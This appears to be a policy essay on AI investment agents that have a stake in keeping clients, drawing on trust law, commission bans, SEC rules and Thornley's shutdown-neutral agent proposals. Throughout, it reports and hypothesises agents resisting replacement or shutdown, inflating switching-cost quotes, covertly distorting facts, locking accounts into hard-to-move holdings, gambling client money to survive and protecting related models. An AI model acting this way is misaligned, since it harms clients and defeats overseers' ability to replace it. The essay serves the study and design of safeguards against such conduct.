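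Arguments are harder to check than numbers. An agent that can no longer inflate the cost might tell the client that the new service "may not understand your tax plan", which she can't disprove with a calculation. Choosing a model that resists openly helps, because the client can weigh an argument she sees but not a fact the agent has left out. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol resisted in SurvAIval, they always argued or stalled, and Zhang and colleagues recorded no covert distortion in either. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its self-preservation cases.

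### The $300,000 account with these measures in place

Suppose again that leaving costs $100 for 80 of every 100 clients and $1,000 for the other 20, and that the agent wrongly quotes $1,000 to 55% of the $100 clients. The deployer chooses a less biased model, lets it reason for longer and tells it to put the client's interests first. The deployer also truthfully tells the agent that the agent will keep serving other clients and that its successor will receive this client's tax records. Suppose these steps together cut the error rate from 55% to 20%, and the calculator catches nine in ten of the remaining errors.

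| | Low-cost clients wrongly quoted $1,000 | Chance that a $1,000 quote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 44 of 80 | 69% |
| Model and instructions changed | 16 of 80 | 44% |
| Calculator added | 1.6 of 80 | 7% |

The 20% and nine-in-ten figures are assumptions. No experiment has combined these measures, and some of them may overlap, since an instruction to ignore its own fate may have little effect on an agent that no longer gives it weight. The calculator contributes most of the reliability in the last row, and it works whatever the agent's motive. With a 7% chance of error, a client could reasonably accept a $1,000 quote, or spend a few minutes confirming it with her broker.

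If the agent has authority to move the account, the client can leave a standing instruction to switch whenever a year's savings would cover the cost. Here switching costs $100 and saves $300 a year, so the calculator schedules the transfer for the following week. The agent can send the client its objections but can't cancel the transfer, and the week's wait costs her about $6. If she would owe $900 in tax, the calculator schedules nothing and sends her the figures.

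These measures would still miss an agent that had filled the account with holdings that are expensive to move, because the agent's $1,000 estimate would match the calculator's. To catch this, the deployer would have to calculate every month what it would cost the client to leave, whether or not the client asks, and find out why that cost rose from $100 to $1,000.

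## Prohibition: banning the stake or what creates it

A warning and a calculator may not stop an agent from filling an account with holdings that are expensive to move. The client accepted the conflict when she signed up, but she couldn't have known what it would cost her, and perhaps the firm couldn't either.

Cases like this are the best argument for a flat ban. A client's consent to a conflict is meaningful when she can roughly estimate what it will cost her, as she can with a fee of 0.25%. She can't do that for a tendency that might inflate 5% of estimates or 55%, that can change overnight with the model, and that may show up as a plausible worry about taxes instead of a number. Testing would help, but the firm that runs the tests earns $750 a year from each client who stays. Under a ban, the client doesn't have to estimate anything, and honest firms lose little as long as they can easily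 do without the banned arrangement.

### The trustee who couldn't keep the lease

English trust law took this approach in *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child and, as it ran out, asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he couldn't hold a child to the usual terms, and the trustee then took the new lease himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, made him hand over the lease and the profits.

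Lord King did not find fraud, and he admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he reasoned that if trustees could keep leases that landlords refused to renew for beneficiaries, they would seldom get a lease renewed for a beneficiary. He had a recent example of misplaced trust in his predecessor, Lord Macclesfield, who had been found guilty of taking bribes the year before and had lost clients' money in the South Sea crash.

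The child lost nothing that he could have had. But only the trustee knew how hard he had pressed the landlord. An incumbent agent has a similar advantage, because it knows how carefully it looked for a cheaper service and whether it could have avoided the tax bill that now makes leaving expensive.

American courts developed the same idea into the "no further inquiry" rule. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) sets out the rule in order to attack it. If a trustee deals with trust property for his own account, the beneficiary can cancel the transaction without proving harm, even if the trustee paid a fair price or the trust made money. An Ohio court explained in 1875 that judges set such transactions aside "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud". *Capital Gains* also required no proof of intent or injury, but the SEC wanted only disclosure in that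 case.

### Langbein's criticism and a reply

Langbein argues that the strict rule made sense when courts of equity were bad at finding facts. Courts can now establish what happened, and trustees keep better records and must disclose more, so a trustee can't hide wrongdoing as easily. The rule also blocks some transactions that would help the beneficiary.

He also thinks conflicts are too common for the law to treat them all as harmful. A dentist who recommends a $1,000 gold crown will profit from fitting it, yet the patient may need the crown. Trust law already has exceptions, such as allowing a bank that acts as trustee to deposit trust money with itself. A trustee can also ask a court to approve a conflicted transaction in advance, and the court then considers whether it is in the beneficiary's best interest. Langbein would also let trustees defend a transaction afterwards. Courts would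 still presume that a conflicted transaction was invalid unless the trustee proved that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

Some US law already goes further. JD Supra quotes the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, under which a person who holds a power of attorney and acts carefully and in the principal's best interest is not liable "solely because the agent also benefits".

The law professor Melanie Leslie defended the strict rule in a response to Langbein, arguing that beneficiaries are often poorly placed to monitor a trustee, and that a trustee who wants to go ahead with a conflicted deal can seek consent or court approval first. Her argument is especially strong for AI agents. Langbein relies on good records, but an agent's log can look normal even when its advice is slanted, and the firm, not the client, holds the log.

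Langbein is more persuasive, though, in distinguishing conflicts that people can avoid from those they can't. A trustee can invest his own money elsewhere, so having to stay away from the trust's assets is a small burden. An adviser can't avoid being the incumbent. Even strict trust law lets trustees take reasonable pay, which gives them a reason to stay. A workable ban therefore has to target something the firm could leave out, such as a particular way of being paid.

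### What commission bans changed

Several countries have banned commissions for financial advice. The UK's Retail Distribution Review stopped advisers from taking commission on new investment recommendations to retail clients from the end of 2012. Clients now agree a fee with the adviser. Australia's Future of Financial Advice reforms banned most commissions on investments and pensions from July 2013, though commissions under older arrangements continued until 2021 and life insurers may still pay capped commissions. The Netherlands banned commissions on mortgages and complex products in 2013 and on investment services in 2014.

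The EU has only a partial ban on commissions from third parties. Since January 2018, independent advisers and portfolio managers have had to give them up. Other advisers can keep commissions that they disclose and that improve the service.

The clearest effect has been on product choice. A 2014 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions. Australia made an exception for life insurance, so advice given under different pay arrangements can be compared there. When its securities regulator examined 202 files of life insurance advice in 2014, 45% of the advice failed to meet legal standards where the adviser earned a large upfront commission, compared with 7% under other pay arrangements. The gap is large, though advisers who chose upfront commissions may have differed in other ways.

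The effect on cost is harder to measure. UK product charges fell once they no longer included commission, but clients now pay the adviser separately, so small investors may pay no less in total. A flat $1,500 advice fee is 0.5% of a $300,000 account but 7.5% of a $20,000 one.

The usual objection to a ban is that it reduces access to advice. The UK's Financial Advice Market Review reported in 2016 that the share of retail investment products sold without advice had risen from around 40% to around two thirds in three years, and several large banks had stopped advising ordinary customers. Tougher qualification rules introduced at the same time and the growth of online platforms also contributed. In Australia, the number of advisers fell from about 28,000 in 2018 to under 16,000 in 2023, but this was years after the country's ban and followed a public inquiry into misconduct, new exams and the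 banks' withdrawal from advice.

The European Commission considered a full ban on commissions for its Retail Investment Strategy. Its financial services commissioner wrote in early 2023 that products that paid commissions cost retail clients about 35% more on average. After opposition from the industry and some governments, including Germany's, the Commission proposed banning commissions only on sales without advice. Parliament and the member states dropped this partial ban too, and their provisional deal of December 2025 relies on stricter tests instead. The British, Australian and Dutch bans were all still in force at the start of 2026. The UK had also designed a lighter service, called targeted support, for people who don't pay for advice, and planned to launch it in April.

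These bans applied to payments from one company to another, which regulators could see. They didn't remove the adviser's wish to keep the client and may even have strengthened it. An annual percentage fee often replaced the one-off sales commission, and that fee rewards the adviser for every year the client stays.

### Agents that have to earn their keep

For AI agents, the equivalent of a commission ban would forbid arrangements that make an agent's survival depend on clients' returns or on keeping clients. Some designs for blockchain agents instead have the agent pay for its own operation from what it earns. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent self-funding when it controls its own money and its expected revenue at least covers what it spends on models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that automatically set aside part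 of their income from services to rent computing power and hire other agents.

The strictest version is in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026). On every operating cycle, the system deducts a charge from the agent's account and rejects the cycle if the balance falls below a "survival floor". The agent can't refuse the charge, which the paper compares to metabolism.

None of these designs covers an agent's running costs by trading a client's investments, but a developer could combine them with the kind of trading agent that Robinhood already hosts. Suppose an agent keeps 10% of each month's trading profit and needs $50 to run next month. It must then make at least $500 for the client this month.

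| Plan | Result for the client | Average result | Chance that the agent survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $300 gain for certain | $300 gain | 0% |
| Risky | 30% chance of a $1,000 gain, 70% chance of a $1,000 loss | $400 loss | 30% |

An agent that cared about surviving would choose the risky plan, which leaves the client $700 worse off on average. It would have no such reason to choose it if its deployer paid the $50 whatever happened.

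An agent can respond to this kind of pressure without being told to. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. They began to produce things, exchange resources and negotiate over opportunities without explicit economic instructions. This suggests that needing resources to keep operating can shape what an agent does, though it doesn't show that the agents would cheat a client.

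US law already covers part of the problem. The Advisers Act generally forbids registered advisers from taking a share of a client's gains unless the client is wealthy enough. A registered adviser that funded its agent with 10% of the profits from a $300,000 account might well break that rule, whatever the agent did. Regulation Best Interest bans time-limited sales contests for brokers' staff because of similar concerns about incentives.

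A ban on survival-linked incentives would have to cover more than payments. In the false-profit experiment, the agent had no wallet, but its instructions said that repeated losses would lead to its replacement. A rule could bar deployers from writing such threats into an agent's instructions and developers from using client retention as a training score. It shouldn't stop a firm from withdrawing an agent that gives bad advice. The agent might infer that poor results will get it replaced, but the firm wouldn't be using the prospect of replacement to motivate it.

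This ban would cost firms little, since a company can pay its own computing bill. But it would leave much of the problem in place, because most models in the role-reversal test favoured themselves even with no money at stake.

### Requiring an agent that doesn't mind when it stops

A stricter ban would apply to the agent itself, allowing firms to offer only agents that have no preference about continuing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has the most developed proposal for building one. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls each possible "life" of an agent a trajectory. Two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both.

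Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. He would train agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length, so that they do useful work, but none between trajectories of different lengths. This pattern is called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

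A POST agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, even if the long one comes with an extra $1,000. An agent that valued the two equally would instead prefer the long one if it came with an extra dollar. Thornley compares the POST agent to someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still can't when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint.

An agent that chose at random between accepting and resisting shutdown would be alarming. Thornley replies that real choices never fix how long the agent will run. They only change the odds, and each option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. He argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Similarly, someone who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the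 spin. The agent therefore never gives anything up to change when it is likely to shut down, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

He illustrates this with an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The agent has to give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, but resisting makes it much more likely to run for longer.

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
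|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent ignores the percentages and compares the outcomes for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it stops early, and 3 instead of 2 if it stops late, so it allows shutdown.

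Such an agent can still plan ahead. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can add $1 to the user's account now, or wait and add $3 at the next step if it is still running. He extends neutrality with a rule that adds up each option's value across the possible lengths of the agent's run. If a dollar counts equally at either length, adding $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. It behaves like a person who is certain she can't change her chance of dying but still saves for next year.

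### A free lie

The $1,000 estimate exposes a gap in this argument. Neutrality rules out resistance that requires the agent to give something up, and typing $1,000 takes no more effort than typing $100. If the agent cares about nothing else that the lie would affect, neutrality doesn't determine which number it gives.

Thornley suggests giving the agent a reason not to resist, for instance by training in an aversion to resistance. Even a weak aversion would help. An ordinary agent trained to care slightly about accuracy might still give up a little of it for a much better chance of keeping the client. A neutral agent with the same training wouldn't, because it gives no weight to the better chance. Neutrality would therefore make a modest amount of honesty training more effective, but it couldn't replace that training.

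The effect of neutrality also depends on what counts as shutdown. Thornley lets shutdown mean the arrival of a particular signal, and his neutral agents can still try to avoid other setbacks, such as a robot being hit by a car. When a client leaves, the model usually keeps serving other people. A perfectly neutral agent might therefore treat her departure as a setback to avoid, unless the developer defines the end of each client's appointment as a shutdown.

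### Training results

The training method pays an agent less for repeating itself. The agent plays the same small game many times and can't remember how long its earlier games lasted. With two possible lengths, the reward for each game is

reward = 0.9^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/2) × (coins collected ÷ most coins available at that length)

where *i* is the number of the current game and *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length. If its first ten games were all short, an eleventh short game earns 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the usual reward. A long one earns 0.9⁻⁵, or 169%. Since the agent can't remember which length is due, its best policy is to choose between them at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

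Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple agents learned to do this on small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks instead and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. The neutral agents collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than ordinary agents did, depending on the training algorithm. The team suspects that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from memorising the training grids.

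Later experiments in the same project come closer to the adviser's problem. The team trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between tasks of different lengths, then gave them a new kind of question, in which they could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely. The average probability of choosing to do so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. That choice remained the most likely answer on almost no questions.

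The Llama model also generalized too broadly from its training and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could extend its run by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. An adviser that manipulated 47% of its departing clients would still be unacceptable. The experiments also tested small models on multiple-choice questions, not in conversations about someone's savings.

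### Objections to neutral agents

Thornley points out that neutral agents can be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn the user $1 legally or steal $2, but stealing almost guarantees that someone shuts it down before it can earn another $100. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. A neutral agent still steals, because stealing brings in more whether the agent stops early ($2 instead of $1) or late ($102 instead of $101). Thornley replies that people can shut such an agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That is a reasonable answer for a developer in a laboratory, but a client whose account the agent used would find it less reassuring.

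Neutral agents judge each option by its average result at each length of life, so they might also arrange in advance to live longer when prospects are good, which would raise the average for long lives. Thornley calls this managing the news and expects it to be rare, because arranging it uses resources. But an investment agent might need few extra resources, since it could buy hard-to-transfer holdings for the clients whose accounts looked most promising during its ordinary trading.

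Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality makes agents worse at their jobs. He describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, but the neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he ends up in jail.

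Thornley's paper anticipates the comparison. The tax-dodger goes wrong because he prefers freedom to jail but ignores how his choice affects his chances of going to jail. A POST agent has no such preference about the length of its life, so ignoring how its choices affect that length isn't a mistake by its own standards. The user may still lose out, as Thorstad argues, and Cullen's team acknowledges that its measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss.

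The loss matters less for an adviser than for most agents. Suppose the incumbent is halfway through a three-year plan to spread a client's tax bill. A neutral agent wouldn't go to any trouble to stay and finish it, even if staying was best for the client. But as long as its training rewarded accurate advice, it could still tell her what she would lose by leaving, and the decision is hers anyway.

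Thorstad also doubts that such drastic training is necessary. His dog wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to continue and still stop on request, if it cares about what people want. His paper is about shutting down agents that could cause a catastrophe, and in that case the request is urgent and clear. A client who asks "should I leave?" hasn't yet asked the agent to stop, and the agent can influence whether she does.

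### Whether a regulator could check

Examiners could enforce much of the ban on survival-linked arrangements by reviewing documents. They could ask who pays for the agent's computing, read its instructions, and check whether client retention was among the scores used to train it. If the agent pays its bills from a public blockchain account, anyone can watch the balance. The training records would be harder to get, because they belong to the developer and an SEC examiner normally deals with the adviser. A firm could also comply on paper but still choose whichever of several sets of instructions kept the most clients.

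Because Thornley defines preference behaviourally, an examiner could test whether an agent has no preference about continuing by observing its choices, without knowing what it wants. The examiner could offer the agent a longer run in exchange for a slightly worse result at every possible run length, and count how often it accepts. A thousand trials would cost little and measure the acceptance rate to within about three percentage points.

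These trials would share the weaknesses of the role-reversal test. An agent could also be neutral about shutdown and still resist losing a client.

The regulator would also have to choose a pass mark. If it required a rate of zero, the trained Qwen and Llama models would both fail, and firms might have nothing to offer clients who can't afford a human adviser. If it allowed 5%, it would be limiting the stake instead of banning it, and firms would still need to tell clients about that 5%. Human advisers have never had to pass such a test, and most would probably fail.

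## Taking the decision to replace the agent out of its hands

Securities law assumes that advisers want to keep their clients, and has never required them to be indifferent about losing one. It deals with this interest largely by controlling who decides whether to replace the adviser and how easily the client can leave.

The strictest rules protect mutual funds. A management company typically sets up a fund, supplies its staff and then charges it for advice, so the fund has little independence from its adviser. Section 15 of the Investment Company Act of 1940, as it stands in the U.S. Code, therefore puts conditions on the contract between them:

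- After the first two years, the contract continues only if the fund's directors or shareholders approve it at least once a year.
- A majority of the directors who have no interest in the adviser must approve each renewal, voting in person at a meeting called for that purpose.
- The directors or shareholders can end the contract at any time, without penalty, on no more than 60 days' notice.
- The contract ends automatically if the adviser assigns it to someone else.

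Directors must also ask for the information they need to judge the contract, and the adviser must supply it but has no vote. An ordinary client who does nothing keeps her adviser, but a fund cannot lawfully go on using its adviser unless its directors vote each year to renew the contract.

Individual clients have no board and no yearly vote. Their main statutory protection of this kind is section 205(a)(2) of the Advisers Act, which requires an adviser's contract to say that the adviser can't assign it without the client's consent (U.S. Code, *Investment advisory contracts*). The U.S. Code also counts the sale of a controlling block of the adviser's shares as an assignment, so a client doesn't have to accept whoever buys the firm.

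A deployer that puts a new model inside its agent hasn't assigned the client's contract, which is still with the same firm. A closer parallel is the next clause of section 205, which requires an advisory partnership to tell clients when its members change. The firm's name stays the same, but different people may be giving the advice. A similar rule would require deployers to tell clients about a new model, as Lange proposes. Requiring clients' consent would be riskier, because the old model could persuade a client to refuse a better one.

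### Fees for leaving

SEC staff have long objected to advisers who penalise clients for leaving. The SEC's *No-Action Letter under Investment Advisor Act of 1940* (2003) quotes a 1987 staff position that a fee structure that does this may breach the adviser's fiduciary duty. In a no-action letter, staff tell a firm that they won't recommend enforcement if it goes ahead with a plan.

But the staff accept some fees that fall due when a client leaves, if the fees pay for work already done. In the programme that the staff approved in their 2003 letter, the sponsor paid a broker for helping each client choose and manage investments. In the version they approved in 1999, this payment was 3% of the amount invested. The client could reimburse the sponsor at the start or postpone the charge, which then shrank the longer she stayed.

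| When the client leaves | Postponed charge | On a $300,000 investment |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 3% | $9,000 |
| Second year | 2% | $6,000 |
| Third year | 1% | $3,000 |
| Later | 0% | $0 |

A client who could save $300 a year by switching would need ten years to recover even the third-year charge. The staff's reasoning is a little strained, since the sponsor paid the broker the same 3% no matter when the client left, and a charge that shrinks with time gives clients a reason to stay. The staff did recognise that the charge could discourage clients from leaving. In the 1999 programme, clients received a separate document about the charge at least 48 hours before signing, or had five business days to cancel without a fee.

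An AI agent can make leaving expensive without charging a fee. If it fills an account with holdings that cost $1,000 to move, it discourages the client from leaving about as much as a $1,000 exit fee would. The staff letters deal with fees and don't clearly apply to such holdings. The 2019 interpretation may apply, because the SEC lists "cost of exit" among the factors an adviser should generally weigh when choosing an investment. The SEC presumably meant the cost of getting out of the investment, but a client who must sell a holding to change advisers pays that cost too.

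A rule could require an agent to get the client's approval before buying anything that a successor couldn't take over. The deployer would also have to keep purchase prices, standing instructions and any tax plan in a file that other services can read, and give the client a copy whenever she asks. She could then leave without the current agent's help.

### An adviser paid for choosing its successor

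An adviser that is willing to leave can also have a conflict of interest. *Rosenfeld v. Black* (1971), decided by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, concerned a mutual fund that the investment bank Lazard Freres had organised in 1958. By 1967 redemptions had shrunk the fund to about $85 million, and Lazard no longer wanted to advise it. Lazard arranged to merge it into a new fund that a subsidiary of Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, would advise.

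Dun & Bradstreet agreed to give Lazard 75,000 of its own shares, worth about $2.8 million. Officially, the shares paid for Lazard's promises to stay out of the fund business for five years and to provide some continuing help. Shareholders approved the merger by about 4.3 million votes to 39,000. The proxy statement mentioned the 75,000 shares but gave only their nominal value of $1 each.

Some shareholders sued, arguing that much of the payment was for Lazard's influence over the vote. The trial judge ruled for Lazard without a trial, but the Second Circuit reversed the decision and sent the case back. It held that an adviser who recommends a successor and helps install it must give up any personal gain from the change, even if the adviser is right that the successor is the best choice. Otherwise the adviser might choose a successor that is less qualified or more expensive, and the successor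 might try to recover the payment at the fund's expense.

As the court acknowledged, the SEC had reasonably warned in 1966 that a strict ban could hurt funds, because an adviser that gets nothing for leaving may be reluctant to make way for a better one. After the decision, advisers also worried that they could no longer sell their businesses at a profit. The SEC's chairman, Casey (1972), asked Congress to allow such profits if, for five years, nobody affiliated with the fund had an interest in either the old adviser or the new one.

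Congress passed a looser version in 1975 as section 15(f). At least 75% of the fund's directors must be independent of both advisers for three years, and the deal must not place an unfair burden on the fund. The directors can't consider what the new adviser paid for the business when they evaluate its contract, so the new adviser can't use the purchase price to justify a higher fee.

Unlike an AI agent, a deployer can be paid for recommending the agent's successor. Suppose a developer offers a deployer a $50 credit for every account it moves to the developer's model. A deployer that moved 10,000 accounts would receive $500,000 in credit. Under a rule like the one in *Rosenfeld*, it would have to give up the credit or pass it on to clients. Under a rule like section 15(f), it could keep the credit if people independent of both developers approved the change.

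Agents in the experiments gave way more readily when they had less to lose, which also parallels the SEC's 1966 worry. Archiving an old model is a smaller concession than the millions Lazard stood to receive, and it gives the model no obvious reason to prefer one successor to another.

An agent may still favour a particular successor even if nobody offers it anything. Some models accepted their own maker's next model far more readily than a rival's. The incumbent should therefore have no part in choosing its successor or designing the tests the successor must pass. Otherwise, it could fill the tests with questions about parts of the client's history that only it has seen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that decisions about an agent shouldn't rely on its own assessment. The deployer can still use the incumbent's old conversations in the tests if someone else selects the questions and marks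 the answers.

### Advice to move money to the adviser

A rollover moves money from one account, such as an employer's retirement plan, into another. An adviser who will manage the new account earns a fee only if the client makes the move. Suppose a client has $300,000 in a workplace plan that costs 0.10% a year, and an adviser who charges 0.25% suggests moving it. She would pay an extra $450 a year, so the adviser's services would need to be worth at least that much to her.

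The SEC's 2019 interpretation applies the adviser's fiduciary duty to advice about account types. An adviser should consider every type of account it offers and tell the client if none of them is in her best interest. In an ongoing relationship, the adviser also has to keep checking whether the client's account type still suits her. The SEC applies the interpretation to automated advisers too, so a registered firm can't avoid these duties by having software give the advice.

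This comes close to requiring an adviser to recommend against itself, but it has two weaknesses as a rule for agents. The SEC tells advisers to consider the accounts they offer, but doesn't say they must look for a cheaper competitor. More importantly, the adviser still makes the judgement. A conscientious human adviser might overcome the temptation to keep the account, but an agent that overestimates what a client would lose by leaving would bring the same bias to the required check.

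### Why fund boards rarely dismiss advisers

The fund rules let a board replace the management company, but boards seldom do. Morley and Curtis (2010) write in *Taking Exit Rights Seriously* that boards in practice "never fire management companies", although they sometimes suggest removing an individual portfolio manager. "Never" is a slight exaggeration, since Financial Planning's *Fund Board Fires its Second Adviser* describes a board that did it twice. David Sturms, a fund lawyer quoted in the article, called termination "pretty rare", explaining that most funds start as offshoots of an advisory firm and that investors commonly believe they are buying that firm's name and reputation.

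Even very poor results may not lead a board to replace a manager. Financial Planning's *Poorly Performing Fund Ignores Sub-Advisor Overtures* describes a fund that had never posted positive returns in the nine years since its launch. Its board ignored a rival manager's written offer to help run it. The article also recalls Warren Buffett's joke about how unlikely independent fund directors are to suggest firing an inept manager.

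The people who choose the reviewers may themselves have a conflict of interest. In *Rosenfeld*, Lazard had selected all eight of the fund's directors. Only five attended the meeting that approved the merger, including two Lazard partners and a senior partner at Lazard's law firm. The two Lazard partners abstained, but the directors were still unlikely to look for other advisers. The rules on director independence are stricter now.

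The Independent Directors Council, which represents fund directors, says directors review the adviser's fees every year "with the utmost diligence and care", often with help from their own lawyers. Some scholars also believe that boards bargain seriously with advisers. Such bargaining could lower fees without any adviser losing its contract, so a low dismissal rate doesn't show whether it happens.

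More dismissals might not have helped investors much. CFA Institute's *You're Fired* (2017) summarises a study that found little evidence that replacing a fund's managers improved its performance over the next two years. The $300,000 account is different because the client is switching for a lower fee rather than in the hope of higher returns. A reviewer comparing AI agents should probably give more weight to fees and errors than to last year's profits.

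*Taking Exit Rights Seriously* attributes the inactivity to how easily investors can leave. An unhappy investor can usually redeem her shares for cash, so she has little reason to campaign for a better board. Morley and Curtis think this is true even of large, sophisticated investors. Whether being able to leave protects investors enough is disputed, and depends partly on how well funds compete for their money.

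Clients of AI agents can usually leave too, but an agent with a stake in being kept may mislead them about what leaving costs. They need accurate information more than a board that can dismiss the agent for them. Few would pay for their own human reviewer, who could easily cost more than the $300 a year at issue, but one review of the product can serve every client. If a yearly review cost $100,000 and a firm divided it among 11,400 accounts, the number M1 Advisory reported, each client would pay less than $9.

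The reviewer shouldn't depend on the deployer for its next contract, or it will have a stake of its own. A regulator could choose the reviewer and charge deployers for the review. The reviewer should also have no ties to the likely successors, as section 15(f) calls for directors independent of both advisers.

### Access the client can take away

A client's right to leave at any time is worth little if she has to ask the agent to stop trading. In the SurvAIval experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that all 15 models sometimes resisted giving up access or computing power. For 13 of them, the rate of self-preservation was at least as high in these decisions as in any other type.

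The broker that holds the account can issue the agent's login credentials and cancel them when the client asks, so the client can replace the agent without its agreement. The agent should have its own credentials rather than the client's password, and no power to create new ones. Otherwise it might still have access to the account after the broker cancels its credentials.

Credentials could also expire after a year unless the client renews them, as in the default in section 15. If she forgot, the agent would lose the power to trade, but her investments would stay where they were. A lapse could still hurt her by interrupting a planned sale, so the broker should warn her well in advance. An agent that only gives advice has no power to trade, so expiry would do little harm but also offer less protection.

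The deployer also needs the right to stop using the model. According to the National Law Review, the SEC penalised a fund adviser $75,000 in a case about a waiver of the right to terminate a sub-adviser that was also helping to select and evaluate other sub-advisers. Similarly, a deployer that promised to keep a developer's model for three years would lose its best remedy if the model turned out to be biased.

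### Another AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer could compare thousands of accounts cheaply, but it might favour the incumbent. Some models protect other AI agents, and the risk is probably greatest when the reviewer and the incumbent are related. In SurvAIval, some agents had to shut down their own subagent or another instance of the same model. In 70% of the cases where they showed self-preservation, they intervened directly, for example by cancelling the shutdown. A reviewer built on the incumbent's model should therefore not have the power to stop a transfer.

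A model may still be a reasonable judge if it doesn't know which system might be replaced. In the role-reversal experiment, models that favoured themselves as incumbents often gave sensible advice when comparing two other companies' systems. The deployer could remove names from the files and give the reviewer only fees, test results and the client's needs. It should leave out the incumbent's account of its work, which might reveal the incumbent's identity and could well be slanted.

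Zhang and colleagues faced a small version of this problem because Claude Haiku 5.5 was both a judge and one of the agents they tested. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judge Haiku's episodes so that no model judged itself. Across all episodes, the two judges agreed 96.1% of the time on whether an agent had shown self-preservation. The judges reviewed completed conversations and had no authority over the agents, which is also a sensible limit for a reviewer of financial agents.

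A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each wrongly favours the incumbent in 10% of accounts, both will be wrong in 1% of accounts when their errors are unrelated, and in 10% when they always err on the same accounts. Models from different developers probably fall somewhere in between, because they learn from much of the same text. A person should review the accounts where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

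Ordinary software can compare the fees, so the reviewer's judgement matters mainly for deciding whether the successor is as good as the incumbent.

### The $300,000 account under these rules

In the first variant, the agent only gives advice. When the client asks about leaving, the deployer shows her the independent reviewer's latest comparison and the broker's estimate of her switching cost. She learns that an equally good service would save her $300 a year and that switching would cost $100. The agent can add its opinion, and may have a good point about her tax plan, but she doesn't need its estimate. If she decides to leave, she tells the broker.

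She may never think to ask, so she should also receive each new review automatically, though this won't help if she ignores them all. If a cheaper service could appear at any point in the year, a yearly review would reach her six months later on average, after she had overpaid $150. A quarterly review would reduce the average delay to six weeks and the overpayment to $37.50.

In the second variant, the broker holds the client's standing instruction to switch, instead of the agent, and permissions change in stages.

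| Permission | Before the switch | During the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Incumbent and client | Client only | Successor and client |
| See holdings and records | Incumbent, broker and client | Broker, client and successor | Successor, broker and client |
| Order or cancel a transfer | Client, or broker on her instructions | Client, or broker on her instructions | Client, or broker on her instructions |

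Once the reviewer reports that the successor is as good as the incumbent, the broker's software checks the cost and schedules the move. The broker should cancel the incumbent's trading access before telling it about the transfer, so that the incumbent can't make the account more expensive to move. This leaves the account without an agent for a few days. If the client is partway through selling a large holding, the broker can first wait for the next planned sale to go through.

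While it had permission to trade, the incumbent could still have raised the cost of leaving. Requiring approval for hard-to-transfer holdings would prevent some of this, but not the steady build-up of taxable gains, which can also be a sign of good investing. The broker should therefore tell both the reviewer and the deployer about any sharp rise in that cost.

These arrangements give the reviewer a lot of power. If the reviewer mistakenly finds a poor service "equally good", thousands of accounts could move to it in a week. The broker could limit the damage by first transferring a few hundred accounts that can move without a taxable sale, and checking how the successor treats them before transferring the rest.
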